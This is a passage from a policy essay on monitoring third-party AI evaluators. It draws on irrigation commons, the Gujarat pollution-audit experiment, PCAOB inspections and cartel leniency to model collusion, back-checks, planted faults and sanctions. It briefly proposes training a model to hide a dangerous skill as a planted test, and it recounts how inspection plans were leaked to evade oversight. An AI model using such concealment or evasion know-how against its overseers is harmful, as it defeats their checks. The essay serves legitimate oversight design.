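Olken suggested that villagers might have been free riding, each leaving the monitoring to others. This would help explain the difference between wages and materials. Workers who don't get paid know it at once and have a strong reason to complain. If a supplier delivers too little gravel, the loss is harder to see, and everyone who uses the road shares it.

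Some mistakes by AI evaluators are like missing wages, because the victim will notice and object. For example, one evaluator might take credit for another's method or unfairly call its results wrong. A test that misses a dangerous capability is more like missing gravel, because the evaluator best placed to notice loses little by ignoring it. Evaluators therefore probably police the first kind of mistake much better than the second, but nobody has tested this.

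Local officials also weakened some of the villagers' monitoring. J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, reports in a French summary of the experiment that inviting people to meetings had almost no effect on corruption. Seemingly anonymous comment forms worked only when schools distributed them, which bypassed the local officials. An AI developer has similar influence over criticism if its employees have to involve the company before they talk to an evaluator.

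The experiment shows that people can know each other well, have a common interest in honest work and still be worse than outsiders at detecting fraud. It doesn't refute Ostrom, because an invitation to a meeting is much weaker than a system with elected officials, paid guards and a court.

### Irrigators and evaluators compared

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between irrigation communities like Valencia's and AI evaluators. In the table below, the facts about irrigators come from Ostrom, but the comparison with evaluators and the likely effects listed are inferences.

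| Condition | Valencia's irrigators | AI evaluators | Likely effect on AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm of a missed fault | The next farmers on the canal, almost at once | Mostly the public and customers, possibly years later | They have less reason to complain |
| How visible work is to peers | Neighbors can watch from beside the canal | Confidentiality and redactions hide much of it | They miss more of each other's mistakes |
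| Clear membership | Everyone with irrigated land on the canal | No agreed list | They can't expel anyone |
| Repeated dealing | Lifelong, often over generations | Frequent, because the field is small | It supports honesty or silence, depending on custom |
| Cost of leaving | A farmer would have to give up the land | Changing employers is fairly easy | They can leave a bad report behind but keep their friends |
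| Who sets penalties | The farmers' own officials and court | No common authority, but developers control access | They have more to fear from developers than from peers |
| Whether the watched belong to the network | Yes | Other evaluators do, and some developers' staff do | Friendship may soften scrutiny without giving them power over developers |

When farmers in Valencia take turns drawing irrigation water, a farmer who is tempted to run past his turn has the next farmer waiting nearby. AI evaluators, by contrast, see least of one another's work when they test unreleased models, which is the work that most needs checking.

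Clear membership would help because a group can only take away privileges it has granted. In Valencia, only farmers with eligible land can use the canal, so they have a reason to protect their access to water, but anyone can call themselves an AI evaluator. Organizations that adopt a common standard such as AEF-1 could define their own membership, though for now a developer can still hire an evaluator outside the group.

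Evaluators can leave their community more easily than farmers can. Farmers can't move their land, so if they cheat, they and probably their children will live with the consequences. An evaluator can publish a weak report and take a job elsewhere before anyone finds the mistake. Their reputation may follow them, but only if people know who was responsible for which part of the report.

The last two conditions concern power. Valencia's farmers can fine anyone who takes water illegally, because everyone who uses the canal is subject to the same rules. Evaluators can't fine OpenAI or exclude it from anything it needs, but OpenAI can refuse to work with them. Friendships with the company's staff don't change this. An employee who talks to evaluators may also have more to lose than the evaluators do, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers showed.

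Ostrom's successful monitors usually answered to the people who used the resource, who would suffer if monitoring failed. A later list, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, includes the principle that monitors be at least partly accountable to those users. Her work therefore does not imply that AI evaluators should simply supervise each other. In AI, the people who would suffer are mostly the public and the businesses that use the models, so the closest equivalent to Valencia's syndic would be someone who answers to them, rather than a committee that evaluators elect from among themselves.

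### Whether evaluators share the harm

The biggest difference in the table is that a farmer suffers from a neighbor's cheating, while an evaluator's leniency mostly harms other people. The leniency game can show how much this matters. In that game, silence can last if d is at least g/c, where d is the weight of the next round, g is the gain from criticizing and c is the harm of being criticized.

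That version assumes that a colleague's uncorrected mistake costs the silent evaluator nothing. Suppose instead that it costs h in every round, as a neighbor's theft costs a farmer water. An evaluator that stays quiet then loses h every time, which adds up to h/(1 − d). If it speaks up, it gains g now and loses c − g in each later round, when both evaluators criticize and correct each other's mistakes. Silence is at least as good if:

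−h/(1 − d) ≥ g − (c − g) × d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and simplifying gives:

d ≥ (g + h)/c

With g = 2 and c = 5 as before, an h of 2 raises the minimum d from 0.4 to 0.8. If h is more than 3, silence can't last, because each evaluator would rather speak up whatever happens afterwards. h is very large for a farmer whose crops are drying out, but small for an evaluator that loses only a line in someone else's report.

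One objection is that many evaluators fear an AI catastrophe, which would affect them and their families, and that their careers depend on being accurate. If so, their h might be as large as a farmer's.

Self-interest alone doesn't support the objection very well. Suppose ignoring a colleague's mistake adds one in a million to the chance that everyone dies. This barely raises the evaluator's own risk of dying, and an argument with a friend tomorrow may seem worse. But an evaluator who cares equally about all eight billion people would count 8,000 expected deaths and would surely speak up. The objection therefore depends on evaluators caring about others, which many sincerely do.

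Evaluators also have to believe that a particular mistake matters, and friendship could do the most harm by affecting this judgment. Very few mistakes are obvious threats to humanity. An evaluator is more likely to find a doubtful score or a test that seems too easy, and could honestly decide that a trusted colleague must have had a good reason for it. The Japanese inspectors cared about their forest and depended on it, yet they kept silent because they judged the damage to be minor, which they could check by looking at the trees.

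Concern about catastrophe also does little for the customers or job applicants whom a colleague's weak test for fraud or discrimination would hurt.

Reputation is a better safeguard when others are likely to discover an evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator that missed an obvious danger may look incompetent if another team can test the same model a month later, but the mistake may never be discovered if the model never leaves the developer's offices. The safeguard also depends on whose respect evaluators want. Wanting the public's respect gives an evaluator a reason to expose a colleague's error, while an evaluator who mainly wants the respect of other evaluators may worry about seeming disloyal.

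The UK AI Security Institute's critique of scheming research and METR's admissions about its own conflicts of interest still give the objection some support. People with no concern for outsiders would have had little reason to publish either, though two examples can't show how often evaluators stay quiet.

Concern for the public therefore narrows the difference between evaluators and irrigators but doesn't remove it. To report a mistake, evaluators often have to act unselfishly and guess how it might harm someone years later, neither of which farmers need to do to report a theft. Evaluators also have to find the mistake first.

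Some irrigation societies in the Philippines give their officials a motive to manage water well by paying them partly with plots of land at the far end of the canal, where water runs short first. If they manage it badly, their own crops suffer. AI evaluators can't receive a comparable stake in preventing a catastrophe, but they could have one in the accuracy of ordinary reports. For example, a public fund could give more work to evaluators whose earlier results others had reproduced, whether or not those results favored the developer.

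## Monitoring the evaluators

A fund that rewards evaluators for reproducible results needs people to repeat their work and someone to assign those people. Other industries have built several institutions for this. AI evaluation should choose which to copy based on the failure it most needs to prevent: an explicit agreement to hide a finding, mutual leniency, or a shared error. The table lists each institution's likely effects, but researchers have tested only a few of them.

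| Institution | Explicit bargain | Mutual leniency | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Developers can't hire an evaluator known to be lenient | Evaluators can't pick friendly reviewers | Helps if the third party picks people with different methods |
| Payment from a pooled fund | A developer can't reward silence with the next fee | Little effect | Can pay for methods that developers wouldn't choose |
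| Random back-checks | Concealment becomes risky | Helps if the checker is outside the circle | Little effect if the checker uses the same methods |
| Planted faults | Expose an evaluator that has agreed not to look | Show who goes easy on whom | Can reveal faults that everybody misses |
| Rotation | Leaves less time to build trust | May help or hurt | Helps if the newcomer works differently |
| Register of ties | Shows who could easily strike a deal | Keeps friends from reviewing each other | Can record shared training and tools |
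| Inspection by an oversight body | Inspectors can demand messages and payment records | Inspectors have no evaluations of their own for others to spare | Depends on the inspectors' expertise |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these institutions comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there that changed several rules at once.

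From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat needed a yearly audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid. Auditors visited in three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke. The system's formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200. The average plant paid about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

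The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random and randomly assigned an auditor to each. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

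The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without telling the auditors that they might. For particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to make a plant look compliant but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

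The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

Plants with the new audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

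Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It ordered or threatened closure, or had a plant's power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. This supports a complaint by critics of AI evaluation that finding a danger achieves little if nobody has to respond.

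### Why the parts can't be separated

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they thought some would fail on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even with some back-checks. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price couldn't have afforded to do the measurements.

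The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started, and only under the new system. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomize its timing and something else may have changed that year.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether rotation is enough by itself. The old system had the same three-year limit, and its auditors still filed many false reports.

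AI evaluators could learn most from the bonus that auditors in Gujarat earned when their reports matched a back-check. Inventing a violation would have cost those auditors money, whereas the supervisor in Tirole's model earns more for bad news and is therefore tempted to exaggerate. A similar bonus for AI evaluators would have to ignore small differences, since two honest tests of the same AI model can give different results. Evaluators would also have to clarify their bans on results-based pay, which they wrote to stop developers from paying for favorable findings.

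Pollution is also easier to check than AI in other ways. Limits are numerical, instruments are standard, and the same plant can be measured again ten days later. More than 30 audit firms took part each year, whereas far fewer organizations could repeat a test on an unreleased frontier model.

### Who chooses and who pays

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

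Who chooses an evaluator matters more than who funds it, because evaluators that want more work have to please whoever hires them. Even if a fund both hired and paid evaluators, developers would still control what they could access. Kalkar and colleagues therefore add an arbitration authority that could order a company to provide the evidence. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding evidence.

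With a common fund, evaluators that now have several clients or donors might come to rely on one source of money. If the fund's managers disliked public disputes, an evaluator that criticized another could lose its main source of income. The fund could also lead evaluators to make the same mistakes by favoring a single idea of good evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit these dangers by having a committee assign evaluations, with members who serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. Evaluators would submit plans before testing, and the committee would compare prices only among plans that were technically adequate. The official who pays evaluators would not see their findings. The fund would also set aside money for newcomers and for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat.

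Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' Frontier Model Forum convene the fund's founding members and provide the first money. This could get the fund running quickly, but developers would have the most influence while its rules were being written. A legal duty to pay would take longer to establish but would make it harder for a dissatisfied company to leave.

### Rotation, random pairing and the register of ties

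Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating evaluators that work with a single developer, as companies listed in the United Kingdom must do with their auditors. But a new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where this takes a lot of work.

Rotation among reviewers has a different purpose, which is to stop two evaluators from trading leniency. The leniency game shows how many reviewers this takes. Suppose that in each round, a fund pairs every evaluator at random with one of m possible partners. An evaluator that criticizes its current partner still gains g, but it faces retaliation, worth c − g, only in rounds when the two meet again. The chance of that is 1/m per round, so staying quiet is at least as good if:

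g ≤ (1/m) × (c − g) × d/(1 − d)

With g = 2, c = 5 and d = 0.8, the right-hand side is 12/m, and leniency can persist with up to six possible partners. If evaluators are more patient and d is 0.9, it can persist with up to 13. Random pairing might therefore prevent leniency across the whole field of a few dozen organizations, but perhaps not among the few that can test unreleased models. It would not work at all if other evaluators retaliated against a critic on behalf of the evaluator it criticized.

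It is better to assign reviewers who will never need a favor in return from the evaluator they review, and a register of ties would help identify them. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Friendships and family relations would have to go in a confidential section that only the people assigning reviewers could read. When choosing who reviews an evaluator, those people could then exclude the evaluator's friends, recent colleagues and recent reviewers.

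A strict register could leave very few eligible reviewers. Ten evaluators form 45 pairs, and if 60% of those pairs had a disqualifying tie, 18 would remain. Each evaluator would have an average of 3.6 eligible reviewers, and some might have none. The register should therefore record the ties of individual people as well as those of organizations. If one METR researcher used to work at Apollo, the fund could keep that researcher off a review of Apollo without excluding METR. Evaluators shouldn't have to avoid reviewing everyone in their specialty, because Li found at the National Institutes of Health that reviewers can be better informed about work close to their own.

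Like evaluators' existing recusal rules, a register would depend on honest declarations. But failing to declare a friendship would clearly break the rules, even if nobody could show that the friendship had made a report more lenient.

### Random back-checks

Back-checks should be hard to predict. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) reports that random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. If an oversight body always repeated an evaluator's biology tests and never its scheming tests, the evaluator would know it could cut corners on the scheming tests.

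Suppose an oversight body rechecks 20% of evaluations at random, and a recheck exposes a concealed finding 70% of the time. Each concealment then has a 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% chance of being exposed. The chance that ten separate concealments all stay hidden is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%, so the chance of exposing at least one is about 78%.

If the checkers are friends of the evaluator and expose only 20% of the concealments they recheck, the chance of exposing any given concealment falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the chance of exposing at least one of ten falls to 34%.

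| Checkers | Share of evaluations rechecked | One concealment | Three concealments | Ten concealments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties to the evaluator | 20% | 14% | 36% | 78% |
| Friends of the evaluator | 20% | 4% | 12% | 34% |
| Friends of the evaluator | 70% | 14% | 36% | 78% |

The oversight body would have to recheck 70% of evaluations to make up for friendships between checkers and evaluators, so finding checkers with weaker ties to the evaluators would usually be cheaper. The 70% figure assumes that each recheck has an independent chance of exposing a concealed finding. If the same friend did every recheck and had decided to say nothing, an evaluator could conceal ten findings with no more risk than concealing one.

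The table also shows that back-checks are much better at catching repeated misconduct than a single act. An evaluator that hid one catastrophic finding would have an 86% chance of escaping even the strict checkers. An oversight body should therefore always recheck the most consequential evaluations, along with a random sample of the rest.

Back-checks find lies more reliably than honest mistakes. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, which made it easy to spot an invented reading. If the equipment had measured too low, both would have made the same error. Repeating an AI test closely can expose concealment, but exposing a shared error usually requires a different test. The checker could first repeat the original procedure and then spend a day or two looking for the danger in some other way.

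### Planted faults

When nearly all evaluators behave well, a monitor that always reports "no problem" is nearly always right. It can skip the work, and nobody can tell its reports from a careful monitor's. Hiring a second monitor to watch the first doesn't solve this, because the second would need watching too.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that holds a monitor accountable for its monitoring, even if monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. The person in charge occasionally arranges a violation in secret and rewards the monitor for reporting it. That person already knows the right answer in those cases, so does not need a second monitor. The violations can be rare enough that people do what they should almost all the time, which economists call virtual enforcement.

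How rare they can be depends on what the monitor has to lose. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs an evaluator w more than a careless one and would find a planted fault with probability p, while a careless evaluation would find none. If a fraction q of evaluations contain a planted fault and the evaluator loses L whenever it misses one, being thorough pays if:

q × p × L ≥ w

For example, suppose being thorough costs an evaluator $100,000 and finds 80% of planted faults. If one evaluation in ten contains a fault, the evaluator must lose at least $1.25 million for missing it, perhaps in future work, to make thoroughness worthwhile. If one in four contains a fault, a loss of $500,000 is enough. Even a thorough evaluator would miss a fifth of the faults, so a single miss shouldn't count as proof of negligence. Some cases should also contain no fault, so that an evaluator can't do well by reporting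 one every time.

Duflo and colleagues considered back-checks a good substitute for planted violations in Gujarat. Pollution varies on its own, so auditors had something new to report on each visit without anyone tampering with the plant. Dangerous behavior in an AI model may be too rare to give evaluators enough to find, so an oversight body could plant violations instead. It could train a model to hide a dangerous skill and submit it for evaluation as an ordinary release, or slip altered transcripts into the thousands that investigators read after an incident. It could also test for leniency by sending reviewers a flawed report under the name of someone they know, as long as everyone in the system had agreed beforehand to occasional tests of this kind.

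Forensic laboratories already use blind proficiency tests, in which an analyst receives an invented sample among real evidence without being told which is which. Ordinary proficiency tests are announced, so they measure how well people work when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center gave its analysts 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018, and that the analysts recognized only 51 as tests. This shows that a laboratory can keep such tests secret, but not that the tests make analysts more accurate.

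Kalkar and colleagues recommend adding blind tests, run by an accredited outside provider, to evaluators' routine work where feasible. Blind testing is harder here than in forensics because a laboratory handles many similar samples, while an AI evaluator may spend four months on one developer and would probably notice an unfamiliar model with no history. Altered transcripts would be easier to hide, but developers' staff might have to help insert them and could warn a friend on the evaluator's team.

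Of the institutions in the table, planted faults offer the best chance of finding an error that evaluators share, because someone knows the answer in advance. But evaluators who all worry about scheming would probably plant signs of scheming and then find them, so people from outside the field, such as fraud examiners or security engineers, should design at least some of the faults.

### Inspecting auditors: the PCAOB and KPMG

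After Enron, inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit, replaced peer review among auditors. The PCAOB decides who may audit American public companies, investigates misconduct and reviews parts of selected audits. Public companies and securities brokers must pay for it by law, and the SEC approves its budget, so auditors can't cut off its money as they did with the board that supervised their peer reviews. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

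Some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors into their countries, so foreign auditors provide some of the best evidence on whether inspection works. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and let clients manipulate their earnings less. The two groups had been similar before inspections began. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter.

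Some of the board's staff then helped a firm they inspected. In 2015, a PCAOB employee left for KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, and brought confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. Others at the board later passed on more of these plans, including one who was hoping for a job at KPMG. The firm had done badly in earlier inspections, and senior people there used the plans to go over the chosen audits again before the inspectors arrived. KPMG admitted the facts in a 2019 settlement with the SEC.

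Former colleagues evaded the PCAOB's oversight even though it had legal powers, secure funding and no audit business of its own. AI evaluation would be at least as vulnerable, because an oversight body would hire from the few organizations it inspected and lose staff to them. A cooling-off period would help, but former staff could still contact friends at the oversight body.

It would be safer for the oversight body to collect evaluators' reports and working files before choosing, by a public random draw, which to inspect. Nobody could warn an evaluator in advance, because nobody would know which files would be chosen until all of them had been handed in. This would work for checks on finished evaluations but not for planted faults, which someone must prepare in secret. As few people as possible should know about those faults, and none of those people should be looking for a job with an evaluator.

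### Two designs for AI evaluation

Brundage and colleagues published their plan in January 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic promised to embed evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues wrote theirs afterwards. Both want a body that oversees evaluators and can withdraw their credentials.

| | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators examine | A developer's safety and security practices as a whole | A particular system in a particular use |
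| Who picks the evaluator | Left open, with standard contracts to limit shopping for a lenient one | An administrator independent of developers and evaluators |
| Who pays | Calls for progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026 | Companies, through compulsory fees to a common fund |
| Form of the oversight body | A nonprofit whose standards need government approval | Governmental or not, but barred from doing evaluations |
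| How it checks evaluators | Inspections, such as a repeat by another auditor with equal access | Reviews of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations |
| Shares in the developer | Lead auditors may hold none directly; others must disclose theirs | Recusal if an evaluator or close relative holds shares directly |

The two proposals differ most over payment. Kalkar and colleagues would remove the developer's choice of evaluator immediately, but only a law could create their compulsory fund, and most of the bodies in their plan don't exist. Brundage and colleagues leave the question of payment open but propose more measures that could start now. For example, donors, insurers and developers could pay a watchdog to publish regular reports on audit quality, including whether auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusions. That comparison would help separate honest disagreement from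 leniency.

Evaluating a whole company also calls for different checks than evaluating one product. Another team can repeat a test of an AI tutor at reasonable cost, but repeating months of interviews about a developer's safety culture would be much harder. The plan from Kalkar and colleagues is therefore easier to back-check. It could also miss dangers that arise inside the developer before there is a product to test, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. Two of the plan's authors organize a project that tests AI in everyday use, the kind of evaluation they say current plans neglect. That is a reason to want other opinions on what evaluators should cover, though it does not make them wrong.

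Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed technical findings to a panel of other licensed evaluators. This has a weakness in a small field, where the evaluator being judged might later review the panel members' own findings. Brundage and colleagues want many of the oversight body's board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, and the dispute panel should include outsiders too.

Existing state laws contain only parts of either plan. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no authority to designate them. California's law on designating evaluators does not require developers to use one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would combine the two by requiring an assessment every six months from an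 evaluator licensed through the Department of Commerce.

### Too few evaluators

Every back-check uses people who could have been evaluating something new, and an oversight body would compete for the same staff. If it hired ten of the best evaluators, the evaluations it inspected might get worse.

Gujarat avoided this problem by drawing its back-checkers from colleges that were qualified to measure pollution but did not compete for the same audits. Universities could supply back-checkers for AI too. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and other academic researchers as auditors, since many already have the technical skills. They would also let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no stake in the company. An oversight body could use both groups in the same way and save its few frontier specialists for the hardest cases.

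Even so, the first oversight body will probably have to break some of its own rules about ties. Brundage and colleagues accept this as long as the body justifies and prominently discloses each exception. If the body also published a count of its exceptions, readers could see whether the shortage was easing or had become merely an excuse for breaking the rules.

### Secrecy

Developers fear leaks for security as well as commercial reasons. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that foreign governments and criminals might try to steal a model through an evaluator. They recommend combining legal agreements, secure computing environments and strict rules for work on the developer's premises. In early 2025, they considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. OpenAI let outside investigators work in its offices the following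 year, so part of the obstacle was developers' unwillingness.

Back-checks would not need to expose models to many more outsiders. If 20% of evaluations were back-checked, an average of 1.2 outside teams would see each model instead of one, and the second team could work on the same locked-down computers as the first. Developers would have to keep a copy of each tested model for a fixed period, because otherwise they could prevent a back-check by deleting the model.

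An oversight body is a bigger risk because its inspectors would see confidential material from every developer. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the body full reports but publishing only a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits. They admit that nobody has yet established how much protection trade secrets need during an evaluation. Companies would be less willing to cooperate if the protection were too weak, but they could use overly broad protection to hide bad results.

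### Cost

Monitoring looks expensive compared with evaluators' fees but cheap compared with developers' spending, at least if 0.05% of capital spending is enough to fund it. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that Gujarat's reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly by reducing the harm from pollution, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI evaluation, because the benefit would come from preventing accidents whose likelihood is unknown.

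Developers may mind the delay from back-checks more than the fees. Most back-checks could take place after a model's release and still discourage concealment, since an evaluator fears exposure next month almost as much as exposure today. But a check meant to stop a dangerous release has to happen beforehand, and a developer racing its competitors will resent every week it adds.

### Who monitors the oversight body

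If evaluators need monitoring, so do the people who monitor them. Duflo and colleagues warn that Gujarat's back-checkers might have begun colluding with auditors if the experiment had run longer than two years.

The difficulty in adding more layers of monitors is finding new people for each one, not the extra work. In a field this small, the people in the third layer would soon be friends of those in the first. The extra work is limited because each layer checks only part of the layer below. If that share is 20%, 100 evaluations need 20 back-checks, those need four checks, and so on. The total approaches 100/(1 − 0.2) = 125, so even an endless series of layers would add only 25% to the work.

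Rahman's contract avoids the endless series of monitors because the person who planted a violation already knows whether the monitor should have reported it. But it depends on that person wanting the truth. An oversight body that feared a scandal might plant only faults that are easy to find, or keep quiet when a famous evaluator missed one. Publishing the planted faults and everyone's results afterwards would let outsiders judge both the oversight body and the evaluators.

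The oversight body can also answer to people whose interests differ from those of evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public authority approve the common fund's budget and that an independent auditor examine its accounts every year. But these controls would be better at catching theft than at catching leniency. A legislature could hold the body accountable to the public, much as Ostrom's monitors were accountable to their fellow farmers.

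But legislatures and governments also have reasons to prefer good news, such as wanting their country's developers to succeed. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government can control the body. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to shield the body from political changes and government salary limits. But more protection would also make it harder to replace the body's leaders if they started protecting the evaluators they are supposed to inspect.

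## Sanctions for evaluators that conceal or collude

Back-checks and inspections deter misconduct only if an evaluator has something to lose when they expose it. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. If an evaluator gains G by hiding a finding, has a chance p of getting caught and then loses F, honesty pays when:

p × F > G

Suppose hiding a finding is worth $1 million to an evaluator and the chance of exposure is 5%. To deter concealment, the penalty has to exceed $20 million, which is more than METR received in contributions in all of 2024. Raising the chance of exposure to 14%, as in the earlier example of random back-checks, lowers the required penalty to about $7.2 million.

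### Alternatives to fines

A fine can't take more than an evaluator owns. If an evaluator has $3 million, a fine of $20 million and a fine of $200 million would both cost it $3 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, its expected loss is $150,000. A fine on a nonprofit also uses up donations meant for testing, and the employee who hid the finding may pay nothing.

Revoking an evaluator's license takes away its future work, which can cost an evaluator with little money more than a fine could. Suppose the license is worth $500,000 a year to the people who run the evaluator, and they expect to keep it for ten years. Losing it would cost them about $5 million, so the threat outweighs a $1 million gain from misconduct only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. Revocation therefore doesn't make up for weak detection.

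Banning individuals from evaluation work penalizes the people who decided to conceal or collude, who usually gain much less from it than their organization does. If a lead evaluator hopes for a promotion worth $50,000 and a ban would cost her $2 million in lifetime earnings, even a 5% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $100,000, twice what she hopes to gain. In AI, though, a banned evaluator could find work at a developer, possibly the one she protected, so a ban would mainly hurt people who care about evaluation itself.

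An oversight body or common fund could also give a careless evaluator fewer assignments. This penalty can be scaled to the offense and doesn't require shutting the evaluator down. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the market would impose a similar penalty because developers would avoid evaluators known for slow or incompetent work. They probably would, but a developer with something to hide may prefer a lenient evaluator, so the penalty works best when someone other than the developer hands out the assignments.

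### Proof and graduated sanctions

Collusion itself would be difficult to punish, because evaluators can be lenient with each other without any agreement that could be proved. An oversight body could instead require evaluators to report any serious error they find in a published evaluation, at least confidentially. An evaluator that knew of an error and didn't report it would have broken the rule, whatever its motive. The best evidence of what it knew would be its private notes, so the rule would also have to require evaluators to keep notes, or people would learn not to write down their doubts.

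A failed back-check is weak evidence of concealment on its own. Suppose evaluators conceal something in 20 of every 1,000 evaluations, and a back-check would contradict 14 of those 20 reports. Honest tests can also give different results, so it might contradict 5% of the other 980, or 49 reports. Only 14 of the 63 contradicted reports, or 22%, would then involve concealment. An oversight body that revoked a license after every failed back-check would mostly punish honest evaluators.

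Graduated sanctions, which Ostrom found in many of the communities she studied, allow for this uncertainty. For AI evaluators, they might work as follows.

| Sanction | When it would apply | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Published correction | An honest error | A little reputation |
| Re-testing by another team at the evaluator's expense | Careless or repeated errors | The cost of the new test |
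| Suspension | Strong evidence that staff knowingly left out a serious finding | Several months of work |
| Revocation, with bans on those responsible | Repeated concealment or a proven bargain | Its future as an evaluator |

Routine corrections would also make criticism less damaging, so evaluators would have less reason to be lenient with each other. If a second test supports the original report, the oversight body should pay for it. Otherwise, honest evaluators could be billed whenever two tests happened to differ.

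Evaluators shouldn't always start at the bottom of this scale. Farmers in Valencia could catch a thief the same afternoon, so the first offense they discovered was probably the thief's first. An evaluator's concealment is much harder to discover, and the first known case may follow many others. When an oversight body finds deliberate concealment, it should re-examine the evaluator's earlier reports before choosing a penalty.

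### Immunity for the first to confess

An explicit agreement to collude is easier to break up if one party has a reason to expose it. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has guaranteed immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions. Competition authorities call this a leniency program, meaning leniency toward the member that confesses.

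Suppose two evaluators have agreed to hide a finding. Each gains $1 million and would lose $5 million if caught, and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the agreement. Without immunity, neither will confess, because confessing costs $5 million. With immunity, the first to confess gives up only the $1 million gain. Let q be the chance that the other evaluator confesses first. Staying silent is then worthwhile only if:

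(q + (1 − q) × 0.05) × $5 million < $1 million

This means q must be below about 16%. If either evaluator thinks the other is more likely than that to confess, it should confess first.

Nathan Miller tested the American program in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using 20 years of federal cartel cases. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he tracked the number of discoveries over time. Discoveries rose soon after the new policy began, then fell below their earlier level. A program that exposed existing cartels and discouraged new ones would produce this pattern. Better concealment could explain the fall, but not the rise before it. Miller estimated that the program increased the detection rate by 62% and reduced cartel formation by 59%, though these figures depend on his model of how cartels behave.

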